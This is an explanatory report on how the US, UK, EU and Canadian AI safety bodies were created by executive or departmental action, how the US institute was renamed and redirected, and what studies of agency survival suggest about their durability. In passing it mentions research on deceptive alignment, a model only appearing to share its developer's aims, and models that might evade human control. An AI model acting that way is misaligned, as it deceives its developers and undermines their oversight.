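# Statutory and executive creation of government AI safety bodies

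## The bodies and the legal instruments behind them

An AI safety body is a government unit that evaluates advanced AI systems for serious risks, whether or not it has power to regulate them. The United Kingdom and the United States each launched one in November 2023, followed by the European Commission in January 2024 and Canada in November 2024. No legislature voted to create any of these four bodies. Several other countries now have similar ones.

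These bodies mainly test AI models. Evaluators get access to a model, sometimes before its release, and measure whether it can do things that would help an attacker, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or giving useful advice on making a pathogen. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others before and after release, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It also publishes its methods and does research, including on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims.

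The US institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It was named the AI Safety Institute in 2023, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* since the autumn of 2026. Its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers, guidelines on security, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST reports that the institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, in April 2026. According to NIST, it also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems at the point of purchase.

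The EU's AI Office does much of this too, but it also helps with enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) sets out its tasks, which include investigating possible breaches of the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models and helping to prepare the Commission's decisions on them. The American, British and Canadian institutes have no such role and depend on developers' cooperation.

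Governments created so many of these bodies at once because, by late 2023, they wanted to know what the newest models could do and had few people of their own who could find out. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. It singled out large models that might help non-experts make weapons, automate cyber-attacks or evade human control. Two days later the British government opened an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the US announced its institute the same day, according to Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023). The Commission gave a similar reason for creating its office, saying the EU needed its own expertise to understand the models and to enforce the AI Act, its general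 law on AI, which was then still a proposal. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the US Commerce Secretary announced a plan for a global network of such institutes, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

Speed was probably a major reason the Commission acted through a decision of its own. It had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU's legislators reached political agreement on it only in December 2023. The Commission's decision took effect within weeks, and the Commission cited urgency as its reason for acting before the Act became law.

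A minister can quickly abolish a body that another minister quickly created. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House of Representatives, raised a version of this concern at a congressional hearing. MeriTalk reports that he called it unhealthy for every administration to start a brand-new agency and said the work needs continuity. He proposes codification, which means passing a law to establish a body that the executive has already created. In June 2026, a House Science panel advanced his bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

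How much such a law would change depends on how far a body's legal basis determines whether it lasts. A body can continue to exist while its mission changes, or while it loses the money and staff to carry out that mission or the freedom to report what it finds. The US institute has survived a change of president, but by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It is not obvious whether a statute would have prevented any of this, and the answer depends on what the various legal instruments do.

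### Four ways to make a body

A statute is an act of a legislature. In the US, both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or two thirds of each house override a veto. In the UK and Canada, Parliament passes it and the Crown assents. The nearest EU equivalent is a regulation that the Commission proposes and the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments adopt. An act that establishes an agency and defines its functions is that agency's organic statute. The legislature must repeat the whole procedure to undo a statute, unless the act contains a sunset clause, which ends a law or a body on a set date if the legislature does not renew it.

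A US president therefore needs Congress to abolish a statutory agency. The courts have seldom had to rule on this, but the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) describes one clear case. In 1973 the Nixon administration began dismantling the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress had established and whose grant programmes Congress had ordered to continue into 1975. The administration relied solely on a presidential budget request that included no further money for the office. A federal district court stopped it and held the plan to terminate the office unlawful "in the absence of any contrary legislation".

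An executive order is a written directive from the US president. Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021) explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute grants a general power to issue them. Lawyers accept the authority as inherent in the office, and the legal effect of a particular order depends on the circumstances. Any later president can amend or revoke an order. Congress can nullify one that rests on power Congress delegated, according to the summary of Richards's report. Biden's order of October 2023 was rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

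Revoking an order does not automatically undo what officials did under it. Later that January, President Trump issued an order (Federal Register, 2025) directing his advisers to review all the policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order. The review would have been pointless if all those actions had lapsed with the revocation.

Executive orders are also limited in what they can do. Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, is typical. Agencies must carry it out consistently with existing law and only so far as Congress has provided money, and nobody can go to court to enforce it. Within those limits, a president can still decide which agencies do which work. Trump assigned the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to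 build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role.

A departmental or ministerial decision ranks below either, and is far more common. The Congressional Research Service notes that many offices inside US agencies have no statute of their own. They are usually based on 5 U.S.C. § 301, the "housekeeping statute", which lets the head of a department make regulations for running it and distributing its business. Secretaries combine this with their authority to delegate work to subordinates. In 1977 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare set up an Office of Human Development Services this way, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, found that the Secretary had the authority to do so.

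Offices created without a statute can still exercise significant authority. For example, a Secretary of Labor created a board to issue final decisions in whistleblower appeals on the Secretary's behalf, and a federal appeals court upheld it.

The same secretary, or the next one, can reverse such a decision just as easily. The Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one part of the department to another in 2003 and moved it back in 2005. In the UK and Canada, a minister can similarly set up a unit within their own department without a vote in Parliament, and a successor can rename, merge or close it.

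The European Commission used a Commission decision, an act by which the EU's executive organizes itself internally, to make the AI Office part of its existing directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. The office is subject to that directorate-general's annual management plan. Despite its name, it is not a "European Office" as the EU's financial rules define the term, which the Commission specified in a footnote to the decision. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council had to approve the decision, and the Commission can revise or repeal it by adopting another. The Commission expressly left open the possibility of revising it once the AI Act had passed.

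Some bodies do not fit neatly into any of these categories, because an agency can owe its existence to both the executive and the legislature. President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency by a reorganisation plan, under a statute that let a president's plan take effect unless Congress rejected it. Congress later let that authority expire, so no president can use it to create an AI safety body today.

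### Creation, powers and money

When people call a body "statutory", they may mean that a law created it, gives it powers, or funds it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The U.S. Department of Commerce created the US AI Safety Institute to support its new responsibilities under Biden's executive order. Section 4.1 of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to produce guidelines for developing safe AI, procedures for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws), and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but it did not mention an institute. The department announced the institute the same week in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). Because the department had created the institute itself, the institute could outlive the order. In June 2025 a new Commerce Secretary remade it as CAISI through another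 department announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), and kept it within NIST.

Creating an office does not expand the government's legal authority. A US agency has only the authority Congress has given it, and an office inside an agency has only the authority its host agency delegates to it. Besides assigning tasks, Biden's order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs and red-team test results. An executive order cannot by itself impose such a duty on private companies, so Biden invoked an existing statute, the Defense Production Act. The institute's own dealings with developers have rested on voluntary agreements.

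It also matters whom a statute names. Congress often gives a function to the head of an agency without specifying an office, and the agency head then delegates it. Because the statute doesn't require a particular office to perform the duty, a later secretary can give it to another office in the department. If Congress names a particular bureau, the secretary has less freedom to do this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department's own lawyers hold that a president may not move a bureau's statutory duties to another Cabinet department without an act of Congress.

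The US Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury except under a statute, so even a body created solely by a secretary's decision depends on money voted by Congress. Congress provides that money through an appropriation, an act that funds a stated purpose for a stated period. An authorization only permits a programme and may name a sum for it. ABC News reports that the US institute is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. When Congress appropriates money to a named body for a named function, the executive generally may not redirect it to a different body without new legislation. A budget line can therefore give some protection to an office that has no organic statute, at least until the money runs out.

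The EU office combines executive and statutory elements differently. The Commission staffed it largely by redeploying officials already in the directorate-general, and it pays the operating costs from the Digital Europe Programme, which the European Parliament and the Council established by regulation in 2021. The office's enforcement work depends on the AI Act, also a regulation, which gives the enforcement powers to the Commission.

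### The four bodies compared

The table keeps the three matters apart and adds the question of who could close each body down.

| Body | Creating instrument | Source of powers | Source of money | Who could abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute, within NIST | Announcement by the U.S. Department of Commerce, November 2023; remade by the Secretary's announcement of June 2025 | Statutory functions of NIST and the Secretary of Commerce; voluntary agreements with developers | Funds that Congress appropriates | The Secretary of Commerce, within any conditions Congress attaches to the money |
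| UK institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision, November 2023 | No statutory powers of its own; developers give access voluntarily | The department's budget, which Parliament votes | Ministers, by a further decision |
| EU AI Office, within the Commission | Commission decision of 24 January 2024 | The AI Act, which gives the enforcement powers to the Commission | Redeployed Commission staff and funds; the Digital Europe Programme | The Commission, by a further decision; the AI Act's powers and duties would stay with the Commission |
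| Canadian institute, within the federal industry department | Ministerial decision, November 2024 | No statutory powers of its own; works through research and cooperation | The department's budget, which Parliament votes | The minister, by a further decision |

All four bodies are executive creations, and in each case the executive could close the unit without a vote on the unit itself. Commentators commonly contrast an "executive" institute in Washington or London with a "statutory" office in Brussels, but this distinction fits the bodies' powers rather than their origins. The EU office differs from the others because legislation backs its work, although that legislation would remain in force if the Commission closed the office and gave its files to another directorate.

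The bodies labelled "executive" also differ from one another. The US institute has no founding statute, but its host agency does, the NIST Act, which defines functions that the institute can draw on. The British and Canadian institutes sit directly inside ministries and answer to a minister. All four bodies, however they began, depend on a legislature to approve the money they spend.

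## What it means for an agency to last, and what studies of agency survival show

A government can end a body's work without abolishing it, so durability here has four parts. A body keeps its existence if it continues as an identifiable organization, its mission if it still does the work its founders gave it, and its capacity if it has the money and staff for that work. It keeps the independence of its findings if its evaluators can reach unwelcome conclusions and report them without a political superior changing or withholding them.

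In a hypothetical country, parliament passes an act establishing an Office of Model Testing, with a duty to evaluate advanced AI systems and advise the minister. In its first year eighty people work there, mostly on whether new models could help someone make a pathogen, and they publish every report. After a change of government, the new minister tells the office to concentrate on helping domestic companies meet foreign technical standards, which the wording of the act allows. The finance ministry freezes hiring, and within two years only twelve people are left. Their reports now go to the minister's private office, which releases only the favourable ones. The act is unchanged, and a directory of public bodies would still list the office.

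That office still exists but has lost everything else. A different minister might instead close it and move all eighty people, with their budget and their right to publish, into an existing safety regulator, where their work would continue much as before.

Researchers who study how long agencies last have nearly always measured whether an agency still exists, because official directories record this. Nobody keeps a similar register of abandoned missions or suppressed reports. A statute also ought to help most in keeping an agency in existence, so these studies are a reasonable place to look for its effect.

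### Why a law should be harder to undo

The usual argument for a statute is that more people have to agree to undo it. To close an office that Congress established, a president needs the agreement of the House, the Senate (where a minority can block most bills) and the committees that control what comes to a vote, so any of them can keep the office open by not acting.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, describes two versions of this argument. In the first, from Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, Congress and the president might all prefer a new policy to the existing one, but Congress hesitates because the president could later change the policy alone. Limits written into the law make the president's promise not to do so credible, which allows them to agree. In the second, from Terry Moe, every coalition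 expects to lose power some day, so while it has the votes, it builds its policy into a structure that its opponents will find hard to dismantle.

Lewis observes that both versions share a weakness, because the elections they treat as the danger can also produce a new majority with the votes to repeal the law. A statute protects an agency only while repeal remains difficult, so Lewis concludes that statutory creation cannot by itself guarantee that a policy lasts. He adds that Congress must also want to keep the agency. If a president cannot easily steer an agency, its policies should stay closer to what the middle of Congress prefers, which gives Congress less reason to close it. Lewis assumed this link because no measure exists for comparing the policies of hundreds of different agencies.

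The argument is weaker in a parliamentary system. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, point out that such systems have no separate president who can block a bill, and that most have a weak upper house or none. A British government with a solid majority can usually pass a bill to abolish an agency as easily as any other. Dommett and Skelcher (2014), in *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform*, find more room to reform agencies in parliamentary systems than in the United States, where the theory originated. A statute should therefore protect an AI safety body less in Britain or Canada than in the United States. Abolishing a statutory body would still require parliamentary time and a public debate, which an internal reorganization does not.

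### How often American agencies die

For decades political scientists assumed that agencies rarely disappear, and Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) seemed to support them. Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 he examined, only 27 had disappeared, and it made no difference whether an agency had been created by statute.

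Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that this method missed many of the agencies that closed. An office that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950, for example, existed on neither of Kaufman's dates. Lewis instead followed the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and that were large enough for an entry in its official directory. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) no longer existed by the end of 1997, although the article gives the share as 62%.

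Whether 59% is alarming depends on what counts as termination. Lewis worked from an appendix to the United States Government Manual, titled *Federal Executive Agencies Terminated, Transferred, or Changed in Name* in the 1995 edition. It lists abolished agencies alongside others that only moved or took a new name. Lewis removed those that had only changed their name or moved whole into a larger agency. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared together with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed.

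An agency can meet that test whether its functions end or move to another agency. After winning Congress in 1994, Republicans targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. They abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. They also abolished the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and functions moved to the third target, the Geological Survey, which survived. Under Lewis's rule, both abolished agencies count as dead, even though most of the National Biological Service's functions continued. Lewis notes that the government rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on, and that a dead agency's functions usually pass to another agency.

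### What a statute adds

Lewis (2002) estimated that an agency Congress created by statute was about half as likely to be closed in any given year as one the executive created alone, after adjusting for the agency's size, wars, unemployment and which party held power. This estimate contradicts Kaufman's finding that legal origin made no difference.

"Executive creation" covers several instruments, and how long agencies last differs by instrument. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, grouped 425 agencies from 1946 to 1995 by the instrument that created them and calculated each group's average lifespan. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, analysed 398 agencies, excluding those meant to be temporary, and estimated the yearly risk of termination for each instrument with other factors held constant. The table's counts and average lifespans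 come from Howell and Lewis, and its last column converts Carpenter and Lewis's estimates into percentages.

| Instrument that created the agency | Number of agencies | Average life in years | Yearly risk compared with an executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 17.6 | About 65% lower |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 18.6 | About 57% lower |
| Departmental order | 172 | 12.1 | About 32% lower |
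| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 | (baseline) |

The average lifespans are rough estimates because many of the agencies still existed when the data ended, and the averages do not include the years those agencies lasted after that.

A department or a minister created the American, British and Canadian AI safety institutes, so the useful comparison is between agencies created by statute and those created by departmental order. On Carpenter and Lewis's figures, a statutory agency has about half the yearly risk of termination of one created by departmental order. The difference between departmental and executive orders is much less certain, and in some of their models it could easily be due to chance.

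Lewis's 2004 article reports that a statutory agency was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last fifteen years than one created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last fifty years. The fifty-year figure looks too high. In the same model, fixed terms for an agency's leaders have nearly as large an estimated effect as a statute, but they raise the chance of lasting fifty years only from about 25% to 35%. By the same arithmetic, a statute should add about 12 points.

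Some protections that Congress writes into statutes had larger effects on survival than the statute alone. The White House budget office normally reviews an agency's request for money before Congress sees it. Agencies exempt from that review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, against 20% for the others. Agencies whose boards had to include members of both parties were more than twice as likely to last that long as other agencies. These protections rarely come without a law. Howell and Lewis found fixed terms in 31% of the agencies that Congress created and in none of those that a president or department head created by order. A bill that merely names an AI institute would therefore leave out the provisions with the largest estimated effects. Lewis's book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* covers agency design in more detail.

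Elections had a larger effect than legal origin. According to Lewis's 2002 study, an agency's yearly risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the one in office when it was created. The risk was highest after a complete swing, in which one party controlled the presidency and Congress when the agency began and the other party later controlled both, and it more than tripled in that case. If a statute halves the risk and a complete swing triples it, a statutory agency after such a swing is in more danger than one created by executive action whose founders are still in power.

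An agency's risk of being closed also changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis modelled politicians who learn about an agency mostly from its rare, visible failures and who hesitate to close it because closure is expensive and hard to reverse. Such politicians would leave a new agency alone at first, close it after some years if failures accumulated, and then mostly leave the survivors alone. The American data broadly fit this pattern. The risk starts low, peaks at about five years and then declines, although the models differ on the timing and the article's conclusion puts the peak at twelve years. The four AI safety bodies are two or three years old, so if they follow the same course, their riskiest period is still ahead.

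### British public bodies

The British studies test whether easy repeal leads to frequent abolition, though they do not isolate the effect of a statute. Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 arm's-length bodies (public bodies outside a minister's direct control) from 1985 to 2008 and counted 420 terminations. Britain has no official list of terminated agencies, so they looked for bodies missing from two successive editions of the government's directories, then checked parliamentary records and the press.

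They defined termination much more broadly than Lewis did, including mergers and replacements because a new organization has to earn its reputation from the beginning. When the communications regulator Ofcom replaced the Independent Television Commission and four other regulators in 2003, the study counted the Commission as terminated, although the regulation of television continued.

The purpose of a body made a large difference, with regulators running about half the yearly risk of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty had expected a difference like this because a government that abolishes a regulator damages its own reputation for keeping promises to investors. Legal form also mattered. Executive public bodies and non-ministerial departments, taken together, ran a risk about 46% lower than that of advisory committees, but this category is too mixed to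 show the effect of legislation. Non-ministerial departments have a basis in legislation, while executive bodies usually come into being under the Companies Act, and the government set up at least one, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, under prerogative powers, which need no act of Parliament. These bodies also tend to be bigger than advisory committees and cost more to abolish.

British agencies appear fairly safe from a change of party, even though a new majority can repeal almost anything. Greasley and Hanretty measured the distance on the left–right scale between each government and the one that founded the agency, and found that it had almost no effect on the agency's survival. They suggest that each party may spare the other's agencies because it expects the same treatment later, or that agencies may adjust to new governments just enough to survive. British governments may also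 build fewer of their own preferences into agencies.

A change of minister may put an agency at risk. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies, which carry out government tasks and have less independence from ministers than the bodies in Greasley and Hanretty's data. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to terminate agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were in no greater danger than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on budget appropriations had some protection.

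The two British studies can both be right. Ministers change more often than governments do, and a successor from the same party may still want to make a mark. The UK's AI Security Institute sits inside a department and attracts much publicity, so it is more like the bodies that James and colleagues studied than like an independent regulator. Good work may do little to protect such a body from a new minister with other plans.

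### Do these findings apply to AI safety bodies?

Statutory agencies in the United States may last longer because of their political support rather than the statute itself. Congress may pass laws only for agencies that many members already want, and such agencies would last longer on any legal basis. Howell and Lewis argue that a president does better to seek legislation when a proposed agency has broad support in Congress, because this secures its future, and creates the agency by order when it has enough support to get funding but too little to pass as a law. Agencies created by executive action therefore include many with weak support.

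Their example is the Fair Employment Practices Commission, which President Roosevelt created by executive order in the 1940s to combat racial discrimination in the defence industries. Congress would not have passed any civil rights law at the time, so without the order there would have been no agency. If the commission is compared with a popular statutory agency, the difference in how long they lasted reflects the politics of civil rights as much as the use of an executive order.

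Lewis tried to address this objection in his 2004 article by controlling for the type of work an agency does, its size, whether different parties held the presidency and Congress when it began, and, in one version, the year it was created. Statutory agencies still lasted longer. But none of these controls measures how much support a particular agency had, and Lewis acknowledges that he had no measure of support among the groups an agency serves.

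Reorganisation plans offer a rough test of whether prior support explains the whole statutory advantage. A plan could create an agency without a majority in Congress ever voting for it, but the president could not then abolish the agency by a simple order. Agencies created this way lasted about as long as statutory ones, whereas they should have done clearly worse if prior support were the whole explanation. This is weak evidence, because there were only thirty of them and most were substantial, but it suggests that the difficulty of repeal itself helps agencies last.

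The Peace Corps shows an error in the opposite direction. President Kennedy created it by executive order over Republican objections. By the time Congress moved to give it a statute, it had 600 volunteers in eight countries, and refusing would have meant a fight with the groups that had grown up around it. Howell and Lewis class it as an executive creation because they record the instrument first used to create each agency. Its long life therefore counts in favour of executive orders, although it has had a statute for almost all of that time. Codifying the US institute would follow the same path, but none of these studies estimates what a statute adds to a body that already exists.

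The studies also cover few bodies like these. Lewis excluded research institutions and any office too small to be listed in the government directory, and Greasley and Hanretty excluded ordinary units inside ministries. An effect estimated partly on agencies the size of the Environmental Protection Agency may not hold for a small testing team within a standards agency. None of the data come from Canada or the EU institutions.

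Even with good data, whether the US institute has survived would depend on the definition of survival. Lewis counts an agency as terminated only if its location changes along with its name and functions. By that rule the institute has survived, because it stayed inside NIST through both renamings. Greasley and Hanretty treat a change of name as one of the breaks that can destroy an organization's reputation, and on that view the institute may have ended twice. The British institute's new name raises the same difficulty.

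An agency can also survive but lose part of its mission. Britain's Food Standards Agency opened in 2000, under legislation passed after a decade of food scares, to give the public a source of advice independent of ministers. In 2010, according to press reports, a new government considered abolishing it. The agency survived, which a study of terminations would record as a success, but ministries took back its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what the label claims. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to those changes.

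Lewis accepts that he might have counted more dead agencies if he had included those whose missions had changed beyond recognition. Carpenter and Lewis considered agencies that budget cuts had left effectively dead but excluded this kind of death from their analysis, partly because they thought it rare. Their data end in 1997, before the US administration began dismantling statutory agencies in 2025.

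## The US institute: created, renamed and redirected without a law

The US institute has operated under two presidents from opposing parties and has had three names and at least four heads, one of them acting. Congress voted on none of these changes. Presidents, Secretaries of Commerce and lower officials made them through orders, announcements and personnel decisions, and the law hardly limited what they could do.

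### Biden's order and the department's announcement

The safety and security section of President Biden's October 2023 executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to develop guidelines and benchmarks, extend NIST's existing guidance on AI risks and secure software to generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content), and help provide testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out AI systems. The order is often credited with creating the institute, but this section did not mention one. The Secretary could have given the work to NIST's existing laboratories.

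Elsewhere in the order, Biden did call for new bodies. He told the Secretary of Homeland Security to use a section of the Homeland Security Act to establish an AI Safety and Security Board, a committee of experts from companies, universities and government. He told the Secretary of Energy to establish an office to coordinate AI work across the department and its 17 national laboratories. He could have included a similar instruction to establish an AI safety institute, but he did not.

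Biden also gave the Secretary of Energy, separately from Commerce, the job of building tools for judging whether an AI system could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. So even under Biden, who wanted the institute, it was never the only body responsible for evaluating dangerous capabilities.

Two days after the order, the Department of Commerce announced the institute in a press release headed "At the Direction of President Biden", which may be why people confuse the announcement with the order. According to the release, however, the department "will establish" the institute. The institute would work on standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide test environments for outside researchers, and cooperate with the new British institute.

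Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* is unclear about whether the institute existed yet. One sentence says it "will be established" at NIST, and another says it "was established" there. A founding statute would have settled the question, but the institute had none. About a year after Biden's order, the Department of Commerce listed the institute among its achievements, saying it had "established, staffed and stood up" the body. The department had also created a consortium on AI safety with about 280 members.

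### Why the institute outlived the order

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A note in the U.S. Code cites section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 for the revocation. Biden's order was the fifty-ninth item on a list, which hardly suggests a considered decision about the institute.

The revocation ended Biden's instructions to the department, including the instruction to require reports from developers on their most powerful models. Until the Secretary set a different threshold, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A future Secretary would need a new instruction from the president, or some other legal ground, to demand those reports. The institute could stay open without either, because the department had set it up by its own decision and developers worked with it voluntarily.

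The institute survived partly because a department, rather than a president, had created it, so nobody had to act to save it on 20 January. This does not explain why the new administration left it open for the next four months. The Secretary could have closed it at any time, and the January order to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order would have given him an easy opportunity.

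If Biden's order had created the institute directly, the revocation would have removed its founding instrument, but the new Secretary could still have kept the staff together under the department's own authority. If the Secretary had done nothing, the institute might have closed, or its staff might have been left unsure of their purpose, whereas an office created by the department stays in place unless the Secretary acts. This difference probably matters a good deal in the first weeks of an administration, when few senior officials are in place, and much less after that.

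Something else must explain the following months. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credits support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours such work, so the account is not neutral, but it is plausible. Companies have little reason to want an office closed if it imposes no rules, and an administration worried about foreign AI models has some use for people who can test them.

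### A new mission in June 2025

In a statement on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced "his plans to reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change again came through an announcement. The Department of Commerce said he was acting under Trump's direction, much as Raimondo had acted under Biden's. That month, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would work with the AI programmes in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

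Lutnick presented the change as a break from the old institute. In his statement, quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But the old institute had no power to limit anyone. It wrote guidance that companies could ignore and tested models that companies chose to share. Lutnick kept the core of that work, saying in the same statement that the department would look for vulnerabilities and threats in US and foreign AI systems.

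The tasks were also less dramatic than the language. SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reports that CAISI was to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift of emphasis towards the potential of commercial AI, while evaluations of safety and vulnerabilities continue.

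MacKenzie thought the core mission continued under the new name, but Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the name marked a shift away from public accountability and reducing long-term risks, towards speed and global competitiveness.

Both have a point, because MacKenzie is describing the staff's work and Carvao is describing its purpose. CAISI kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, as its April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. But Commerce had founded the institute to lead government work on "AI safety and trust", whereas Lutnick made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. An office with the new purpose can still find a serious flaw in an American company's model, but it has less reason to publish the flaw, and staff who want to publish it have less support from their mission when they argue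 with a superior.

No law prevented Lutnick from renaming and redirecting the institute. Congress had never defined its mission, and NIST's statutory functions were broad enough to cover both the old mission and the new one.

### Frontier testing goes elsewhere

A year later, Trump changed the institute's position through Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which does not mention the institute. The order deals with the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

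Trump gave the assigned departments 60 days to build a classified cyber test and set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, decides which models qualify. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

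Commerce has only a consulting role in designing the test and the framework. The order lists the officials whom the NSA's director should consult on whether a particular model qualifies, and Commerce is not on the list. The order also does not name CAISI, although Lutnick had made it the main place for companies to go for testing.

Secrecy is a more ordinary explanation for this than a snub to CAISI. A good test of whether a model could help attack a military network will contain secrets. The NSA keeps such secrets and knows how real attacks work, while CAISI's remit is unclassified evaluation. Biden had also spread the testing of dangerous capabilities across departments. Still, the practical effect on CAISI could be large. A developer about to release a model has little time and few engineers to spare for government testers, and a company that has just given the NSA a month's access may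 not want to go through the same process with NIST.

If Congress had given CAISI a duty to evaluate frontier models, that duty would have survived the order, which contains a standard clause leaving intact "the authority granted by law" to any department or agency. But the duty would not have stopped Trump from asking the NSA to do similar work with its own powers and money. It is harder for a statute to make companies and presidents rely on an office than to assign that office a task.

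### "Super intelligence"

The third name followed from a change in the government's term for AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), the order makes "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications.

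In this case, existing law limited what the executive could change. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order applies to "non-statutory documents". A president cannot edit an act of Congress, and the relevant acts say "artificial intelligence". Biden's 2023 order also took its definition of AI from federal statute. Trump therefore gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Only Congress can put that definition into a statute.

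No statute set the institute's name, so it could be changed at once. By early November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Somebody must have chosen to reword the name beyond what the order required, because simply replacing "AI" would have produced a Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The new name also puts innovation before standards. The description of the institute's work barely changed. NIST still calls it industry's primary point of contact for testing and research, but now refers to "commercial SI systems" instead of "commercial AI systems".

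Changes to a body's name are a poor guide to changes in its mission or importance. Lutnick's renaming of the institute in 2025 came with a new mission, but the 2026 renaming did not. The order that may have done most to reduce the institute's importance was issued between the two and did not change its name.

Agencies have adopted the new term at different speeds. NIST changed its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), within a day of the order, though its best-known publication is still called the AI Risk Management Framework. In *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), an explainer that predates the order, NASA says it is working to update its communications. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still used "AI", even though Trump had called people who do not use his term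 "the enemy".

NIST, which hosts the institute, followed the president's wishes quickly even though it has a founding statute. The statute gave its managers no reason to resist, since a president may tell agencies what words to use in their own documents. NIST's example is some reason to doubt that a statute would make the institute slower to follow a president's wishes.

### Directors and reports

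The institute's leadership has been less stable than its legal position. Raimondo appointed the first director without a Senate vote, and no law sets the director's term or the grounds for dismissal. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and fired him within days, ABC News reports. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been the institute's acting director since then.

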